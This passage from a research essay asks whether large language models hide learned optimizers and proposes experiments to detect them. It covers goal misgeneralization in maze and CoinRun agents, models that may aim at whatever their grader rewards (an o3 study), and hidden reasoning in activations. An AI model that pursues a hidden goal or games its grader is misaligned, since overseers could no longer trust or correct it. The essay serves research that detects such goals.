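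Simple operations that text prediction constantly needs, such as copying and grammatical agreement, seem to appear in models of different sizes. But none of these studies looked for a procedure that updates beliefs from rewards, compares plans or represents an objective.

### Arguments for extrapolating

The argument from optimality, that the best policy must use past observations, applies to networks of any size, from 48 units to a trillion weights. It is the soundest reason to extrapolate from the bandit agents, but it supports only the adaptation claim, and only if training gets near the optimum. Training did not get near the optimum on Norman and Clune's bandit.

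Another argument is that a large network can represent any learning algorithm a smaller one can, because it can leave its extra parts idle. But it also has room for more alternatives, including bigger stores of memorized answers. In the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues, wider networks needed more training tasks before they became general learners.

Allen-Zhu writes that "existence is cheap; learnability is everything". For example, some of the 64 models had a built-in rule for correcting what they had already stored, similar to the Rescorla–Wagner rule, while others only added new information to their memory. The models with the correcting rule did better at first, but their advantage nearly vanished when Allen-Zhu gave both kinds a lightweight extra component called a Canon layer, which mixes each token with the three before it. The correcting rule may have been helping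 mainly by mixing neighbouring tokens. A network can therefore have a built-in learning rule and benefit from it for some other reason.

Frontier training has also moved closer to the 2016 method. Developers now follow text prediction with reinforcement learning on many tasks, and their models keep long records of what they have tried. If a coding model runs a test, reads the error and is rewarded only when a later version works, training favours learning from the error. This strengthens the case that such training produces adaptation. However, training on separate tasks, each attempted once, does not reward exploring in one attempt to do better in the next. ORBIT's training added that incentive. Also, because a reasoning model can write down what it learns, reinforcement learning may teach it to write good notes instead of producing a hidden algorithm.

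Finally, results from small experiments have sometimes held in larger models. Allen-Zhu's idea for Canon layers came from synthetic tasks and models with fewer than 100 million weights. In transformers with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, the worst run with the layers had a better average score on 13 benchmarks than the best run without them, at every size and amount of training. A medium-sized test, with 1.3 billion weights but only 100 billion tokens of text, had mostly failed to show the benefit, so the toy tasks were the better guide. This record is impressive, but it concerns which architecture performs better, which benchmarks can measure. Nobody has a comparable record of predicting which algorithm a large model will learn.

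### A discount for doubtful relevance

Bayes' rule can take doubts about relevance into account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small network shows some result, and that the hypothesis is that large models contain learned optimizers. If the small network is relevant to large models, the result has probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.3 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 3. If the network is not relevant, the result has probability 0.6 either way. Suppose also that the probability of relevance is 0.2, whether or not the hypothesis is true. Then

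P(result if true) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66

P(result if false) = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.54

and the ratio falls from 3 to 0.66/0.54, or about 1.2. The next table shows what happens to a 30% credence in the hypothesis at different levels of relevance.

| Probability of relevance | Likelihood ratio | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 56% |
| 0.8 | 2.3 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 42% |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 34% |

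Which row applies depends on the claim. A high figure seems fair for copying and other simple operations because they recur often. There is little basis for any figure for search, because no one has traced a planning mechanism from a small network to a frontier model.

Doubtful relevance also limits how much a better toy experiment can support the hypothesis. If the small network is relevant, a perfect experiment's result is certain when the hypothesis is true and impossible when it is false. But with the probability of relevance still at 0.2, the ratio would be 0.68/0.48, or about 1.4, and the 30% would rise only to 38%. The original, imperfect experiment would raise it to 42% if researchers could increase the probability of relevance to 0.5.

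## Experiments that would carry more weight

An experiment is informative if the rival hypotheses predict different results and the system it tests is close to the one in question. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to the hypothesis that a particular frontier model contains a learned optimizer. Researchers run a test on that model that has a 0.7 probability of a positive result if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. A positive result multiplies the odds by 7, which raises the probability from 30% to 75%. A negative result multiplies the odds by one third (0.3/0.9), which lowers the probability to 12.5%.

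The table compares this test with the earlier bandit example and its invented probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95.

| Test | Chance of a positive result | 30% after a positive result | 30% after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit experiment | 96% | 31% | 8% |
| More informative test | 28% | 75% | 12.5% |

People would have learned a lot if the bandit experiment had failed, but there was little reason to expect it to fail. A better test would change people's credence substantially whatever the result.

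The figures also apply only if the researchers tested the frontier model itself. The same result from a small network of doubtful relevance would change the credence much less.

Tests that can distinguish between the hypotheses already exist for small networks. For example, Chen and colleagues used two conditions to tell exact posterior samplers from good imitations.

### What Hubinger proposed in 2019

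In 2019, Evan Hubinger posted a list of possible experiments on inner alignment, followed by a fuller plan for the one he most wanted to see. In that plan, an agent trains on small mazes where a green arrow always marks the end, and is then tested in a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. The agent might get lost, reach the end, or competently navigate to the arrow. The last outcome would be a failure of inner alignment.

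In 2021, Langosco and colleagues ran experiments very close to the one Hubinger most wanted, and their agents failed as expected. Hubinger had assumed that an agent would need some kind of internal search to fail in this way. Rohin Shah disagreed in the comments, because rules of thumb that look nothing like search can also keep working in new settings. The CoinRun agent supports Shah's view because it had no apparent need to search, so the experiment turned out to be poor evidence about learned optimizers.

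Other items on his list have fared unevenly:

| Proposal | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Train an agent where several goals earn the same reward, then separate them | Langosco and colleagues did this with coins, cheese and keys |
| Find out whether training can produce search | The Sokoban studies found competing routes inside a network |
| Give an agent its last reward as an input, then change that input after training | Kwon and colleagues swapped scores in prompts, and Højmark and colleagues changed what o3 believed about its grader |
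| Give a language model a new game and work out which objective fits its actions | Models now learn unfamiliar games, but the tests score success and do not infer an objective |
| Let an agent raise its reward in the next episode and see whether it does | ORBIT rewards success in later attempts on purpose, so it does not show whether this would arise unasked |

The proposal to change the reward input is a good example of a test that can distinguish between hypotheses. If training has fixed the goal in the agent's weights, the agent should keep pursuing the old reward or do badly on both the old and new rewards. If its goal refers to the input, it should pursue the new reward. Hubinger has since called the two posts somewhat outdated. Most of the proposals measure only behaviour, and researchers can now do much more with a network's internal states.

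### The same game at increasing sizes

Four experimental designs would improve on the existing evidence, and all four can use the same game. A courier has to reach a depot while paying as little as possible in tolls. The model reads a record of earlier trips, which lists individual stretches of road in scrambled order, and then chooses the courier's first road. Every episode has new tolls and new invented place names.

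| Route | First toll | Second toll | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through Arvo | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Through Belk | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A model that takes the cheapest first road goes through Arvo, while one that compares the total tolls on each route goes through Belk. The researchers can choose tolls so that the shortcut succeeds in only half of the episodes, while comparing whole routes can succeed in all of them. They should also make other shortcuts fail half the time, such as avoiding the most expensive single road, which happens to work here. Longer routes with more junctions make shortcuts less accurate and require more search.

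In the simplest design, researchers give this game to at least five models from one family, all trained on the same text, with the largest at least 100 times the size of the smallest. The models answer without writing out any reasoning. Two hundred episodes per model give a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to tell 50% from 70%.

Researchers should publish what each hypothesis predicts before the first run. If larger models search better, they should be able to handle longer routes. If they only recognize familiar puzzles, they should improve on well-known place names and common wordings but not on invented names and longer routes. The researchers should also forecast the largest model's score from the scores of the smaller ones. Registering these predictions would prevent the kind of after-the-fact adjustment that weakened the evidence for GD++.

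In the main control episodes, the record lists the tolls against the wrong roads, so success measured by the true tolls should fall to chance. Each model also has to pass a simple check, such as reporting the last toll on a named road. *TextBandit* (2025), which tested language models on bandit problems described in words, shows why this check is needed. With written reasoning removed, Qwen3-4B chose the best arm 89.2% of the time and the larger Qwen3-8B only 37.5%. The larger model kept trying to reason when it should have given a short answer, so its lower score may reflect trouble with the format more than weaker learning.

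Experiments would also need to test more than two model sizes. Demircan and colleagues compared only two sizes of Llama, so they could not tell whether the ability to learn their game grows gradually or appears suddenly as models get larger.

If success stayed at 50% at every model size on episodes where the cheapest first road is wrong, while larger models did better on the other episodes, that would be evidence against search in the activations. Anyone can run this experiment on open-weight model families. For a closed frontier model, only the developer is likely to have smaller versions trained the same way.

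### Altering a learning signal

Success at the game would not show how a model compares routes. For that, researchers need to find a quantity inside the model that drives its learning, change it, and check that later choices change by the predicted amount. Suppose the model learns tolls by the Rescorla–Wagner rule, with a learning rate of 0.5 that the researchers have estimated from its ordinary play. The experiment could then go as follows:

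1. On one set of games, find the direction in the activations that best tracks the error in the model's toll estimates, meaning the toll it paid minus the toll it expected. Measure how far the activations move for each unit of error, then fix the direction for good.
2. In a new game, wait until the model reads that the road from Belk to the depot cost 2, as expected. Push the activations along the direction as if the toll had been higher by some amount e.
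3. Compare the model's next choices with the prediction.

The edit should raise the model's estimate for that road by 0.5e, which brings its total for the Belk route to 4 + 0.5e. The total for the Arvo route is 6, so the model should switch to Arvo when e is larger than 4 and stay with Belk when it is smaller. If the model's choices are somewhat random, the switch would be gradual but still centred near 4. If the signal only made the model less confident, there would be no reason to expect a switch at that point.

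The same edit can test whether the model searches or uses stored values. The model would start a trip at Corrin, where it has never been, with one road to Belk and another that avoids it. After the edit, a model that adds up tolls along each route should be less likely to go through Belk. A model that stores a value for each first choice has nothing stored for Corrin, so the edit should not affect its choice there until it has made some trips from Corrin.

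Demircan and colleagues say that their task-specific autoencoders are unsuitable for finding the same signals in arbitrary tasks. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) give better evidence of transfer in *The Value Axis*. They used 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. They then used Qwen3-8B's activations on this text to compute a direction that separates the words before the player has satisfied the rule from the words after.

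The direction also worked for 25 held-out rules. Since "after" always comes later in the paragraph, a direction that tracked position could do well on that test too. The results on other tasks are harder to explain this way. Pushing the activations toward high value made the model backtrack less on competition mathematics problems, and pushing them toward low value made it backtrack more. These edits changed the model's confidence in its current approach, which is different from changing what it learns from a particular result.

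Changing a model's behavior by pushing it along a direction does not show that the model needs that direction. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a text maze where a wind carried the player to a tile worth +15 or −15, sometimes after a warning. Pushing Qwen3-4B along a direction that separates good outcomes from bad ones changed 3.8% of its moves, compared with at most 1% for random directions. Bad warnings changed about 41% of moves, and good warnings about 24%. Removing the direction barely reduced the measured difference between the model's behavior after good and bad warnings, from 0.313 to 0.303. The model therefore responds to being pushed along the direction but does not seem to need it, at least in the layer tested.

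*Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) found error signals in language models that could have driven learning from the prompt, but the signals had no causal role in the models' output. Researchers should therefore test both adding to such a signal and removing it. If removal has no effect, they should try removing the signal from several layers at once, because Llama's later layers recovered a signal like the one that Demircan's group had deleted.

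Precise predictions are possible in principle. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, modelled how Llama-3.1-8B comes to answer questions in the manner of a persona shown in its prompt. In their account, examples and activation edits both add to the log-odds that the model gives to the persona:

log-odds = starting value + effect of the edit + evidence from the examples.

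If an edit adds 2 units of evidence and the examples so far have added 1, the model should behave as if it had received 3. The fitted model predicted Llama's answers at edit strengths left out of the fit, with an average correlation of 0.98. Predicting answers at strengths between those already measured is much easier than predicting behaviour in a new game, and adopting a persona is closer to locating a task than to learning one. But the study is still a useful example of a numerical prediction about an intervention.

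The controls need as much care as the intervention. The usual control is a random direction of the same size. For example, *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that silencing neurons that track value stopped neurons in later layers from predicting TD errors, while silencing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The paper presents this as preliminary evidence.

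The researchers should also repeat the whole search on a copy of the model with random weights. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that almost any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map between them is flexible enough. Their maps got perfect scores even on untrained language models, for the task of completing a sentence about John and Mary with the right name. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they report that standard quality scores were often about as good for random networks as for trained ones. If the search finds an equally good error signal in the random copy, finding one in the trained model is no evidence of learned structure, and any such evidence would have to come from the edits.

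If editing the signal changed choices no more than random edits did, and removing the signal left learning intact, those results would count against the proposed algorithm. If the edits worked at Belk but made no difference at Corrin, the model would have a learning algorithm but probably no search. The experiment requires access to activations, so outsiders can run it on open-weight models but not on most frontier ones.

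### With and without written reasoning

The courier game can also show how much of a model's learning takes place in its notes. The researchers would run the same episodes in several ways, always leaving the correct record of trips in the prompt:

| Condition | If the model compares routes in its notes | If it compares them in its activations |
|---|---|---|
| No writing | Falls to the level of a shortcut | Still finds the cheapest route |
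| Meaningless filler as long as the notes | Falls to the level of a shortcut | Finds it at least as often |
| Own notes, with two tolls swapped | Chooses by the swapped tolls | Chooses by the true record |

The filler controls for computing time, because a model might do better with extra steps even if what it writes during them is worthless, as the Sokoban agent did when it paced in circles.

Reasoning does improve play in simpler games. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) reports that reasoning made language models explore more deliberately and lowered their regret on standard bandits. With reasoning, the models matched people when the payoffs stayed fixed, but explored less effectively than people when the payoffs changed. This kind of comparison cannot show whether the reasoning text itself mattered or only the time spent producing it.

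Editing the text is more informative. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted agents' reasoning and inserted text favouring the second most likely action. When an agent assigned a probability below 70% to the action it would eventually take, its preference switched every time. When that probability was 95% or more, its preference switched in 62.5% of cases. Inserting a neutral sentence changed the preferred action in only 9.6% of cases.

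These effects are large, but they have the same limitation as a successful push in the maze. A sentence favouring another action is close to an instruction, and a model may follow it even if it doesn't normally use its notes to decide. Swapping two tolls is a subtler edit, because the notes still contain no recommendation and the model has to work out the consequences.

A hidden optimizer would become less likely if the model did no better than a shortcut when it could not write, and followed the swapped tolls when it had notes. The written procedure might still meet the 2019 definition, but people could read it and check its objective. A model trained to reason at length may fail without writing only because it has had no practice at short answers, so the researchers could first train it to answer briefly on unrelated tasks. Outsiders can edit the notes of open-weight models, but if a company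 withholds its model's raw reasoning, only that company can run the full experiment.

### Checkpoints from one training run

If reinforcement learning builds an inner procedure in a language model, saved checkpoints should show when it appears. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, September 2026) is a good guide to what is feasible. Du's group trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems and compared 13 checkpoints from the first 600 steps. They trained a single autoencoder on activations from all the checkpoints together, then used it unchanged on each. Separate autoencoders would have numbered their features arbitrarily, making it impossible to track a feature across checkpoints.

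Only about ten of its 12,288 features changed much, and about 86% of the total strengthening took place in the first 50 steps. The features that grew stronger mostly responded to formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas. The researchers then pushed the original model along those features, without any reinforcement learning:

| Model | Right answer in the required format | Right answer in any format | Used the required format |
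|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original, with the features strengthened | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Training more than tripled the model's success as measured by the reward, which required the right format. Most of that gain came from presenting answers in a way the grader could read. Du and colleagues say the edit recovers about 80% of the gain, while the figures in the table imply that it recovers all of it. The confidence intervals are wide enough for either. Anyone who compares checkpoints to look for a new inner procedure will first have to separate improvements in the answers from improvements in how they are presented.

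The study also found a set of features that the trained model needed for arithmetic. Removing them lowered its score on a set of school problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing formatting features changed the score by less than one percentage point. But adding the arithmetic features to the original model recovered only 6 of the roughly 34 points that training had added. This is the reverse of the maze result, where adding worked and removing did not, which is another reason to test both.

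Du and colleagues conclude that short training runs mainly bring out abilities the model already has. A related model solved 29 problems only after training, but the untrained version found the right answer to each within 64 attempts. This does not rule out a learned optimizer, since training on text prediction could have produced one earlier. A longer run of 2,000 steps, however, raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, counting answers in any format. The interventions gave clear results only in the smallest of three model sizes. The autoencoder also learned its features from the last token of each problem, so it may miss a procedure that operates only while the model is writing its solution.

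Li and colleagues came closer to addressing the question of inner procedures by running the same maze tests before and after one training run. In the original model, removing the outcome direction in three layers reduced the difference between the model's behaviour after good warnings and after bad ones by 2%, which could be chance. After reinforcement learning on mazes, removing it reduced the difference by 19%. The direction also predicted the remaining reward much better than before. Training had apparently made the model rely on a signal it had hardly used.

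In the full design, a laboratory would add the courier game to a large training run and save at least 20 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, researchers would measure the model's success on new maps and repeat the edits at Belk and Corrin, using the same set of features each time. If training builds a search that explains the model's improvement, the edits should have a larger effect as the model gets better at new maps.

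An experiment could test what the learned procedure aims at by training a model on maps where the route with the lowest tolls always has the fewest bridges. New maps where those two routes differ would then show which one the model prefers. The model might also aim at whatever it believes the grader rewards, which the contrastive documents from the o3 study would test. If the model chose routes with fewer bridges, and editing its estimate of the bridges on one road changed its choice among whole routes, that would be evidence for both search and a separate goal. No experiment so far has provided evidence for both in one system.

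The control would be a second run of equal length with rewards assigned at random. Repeating the main run with a different random seed would show how much the timing varies. If success rose but the edits never had more effect than in the random-reward run, that would be evidence against a learned optimizer. If the edits already worked fully at the first checkpoint, the model would have learned the procedure from text prediction, and the run could show only whether the procedure's objective changed.

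Outsiders can do this with small models, or with open ones such as Olmo 3, whose developers publish checkpoints. For a frontier model, only the lab that trained it has the checkpoints, the grader and the record of rewards. Apollo Research could study o3's checkpoints because it worked with OpenAI.
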